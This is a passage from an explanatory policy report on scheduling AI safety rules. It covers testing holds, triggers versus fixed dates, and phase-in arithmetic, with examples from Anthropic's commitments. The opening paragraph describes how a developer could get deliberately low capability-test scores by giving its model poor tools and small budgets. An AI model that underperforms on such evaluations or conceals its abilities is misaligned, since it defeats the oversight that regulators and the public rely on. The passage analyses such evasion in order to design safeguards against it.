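Triggers also give developers a reason to hide what their models can do, which is another form of the ratchet effect. If a cyberattack test decides whether a hold lasts 5 days or 30, a low score saves the developer 25 days. METR chooses software tools for each model it tests and checks that the model had enough computing budget. A developer testing its own model could get a low score without faking anything, by giving the model poor tools and a small budget.

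Anthropic, by contrast, declared that it had met its threshold based on models it hadn't built yet. But it did so in a prospectus, and companies can be sued for misleading investors. A regulator could create a similar incentive to be truthful by penalising false statements about a model's abilities. It could also choose the testers itself, or require the 30-day hold unless the developer shows that its model lacks the ability.

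If the 30-day hold takes effect at the trigger or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, a developer that conceals an ability can delay the hold only until that date. The date also protects the public if the tests miss something.

### Combining the two schedules

Different parts of a standard can follow different schedules. The case for full stringency from the start is strongest for rules meant to prevent irreversible harm. Reporting and audit duties suit a phase-in better, because a developer can correct a badly written report and auditors need practice.

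| Requirement | Possible schedule |
|---|---|
| Protection against theft and mass-casualty misuse | In full from the first day for any model that could cause such harm |
| Testing hold for other models | 5 days, rising to 30 on fixed dates |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents from the first day, minor ones a year later |
| Outside audits | A trial year without fines, then published results and fines |

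Suppose dangerous models get the full 30-day hold immediately, while other models follow the phase-in. If a developer's first three models are not dangerous but all its later ones are, its first six holds last 5, 10, 15, 30, 30 and 30 days, or 120 days in total. The total would be 105 days under the ordinary phase-in and 180 days if every model got the full hold from the start. The mixed schedule gives every dangerous model the full hold and adds 15 days to the ordinary phase-in.

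If a developer's first model is already dangerous, the mixed schedule imposes full stringency from the start. Today's leading developers may be in this position, given the hacking abilities of models such as Claude Mythos Preview. They would then have to meet the most expensive requirements immediately, while companies with weaker models would get a phase-in.

A trigger can also reintroduce a sudden jump in stringency, which worked less well than gradual steps in the laboratory. In the mixed example, the hold rises from 15 days to 30 at once. The regulator would therefore need to have penalties ready before the first model reaches the trigger.

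Anthropic already uses dates and triggers together. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed, but it finished in October 2026. A deadline like this can get a safeguard ready before a trigger makes it necessary.

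Anthropic has also started with a lenient version of a newer requirement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes what the company is doing voluntarily. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, but he didn't say when or what would prompt the change.

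The wait also covers a developer's use of a model to build its successor, which can happen during a hold before release. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei wants the law to make developers assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and to let regulators block either step. For the gravest risks, full protection from the start would therefore have to begin before training, months before the 30-day hold.
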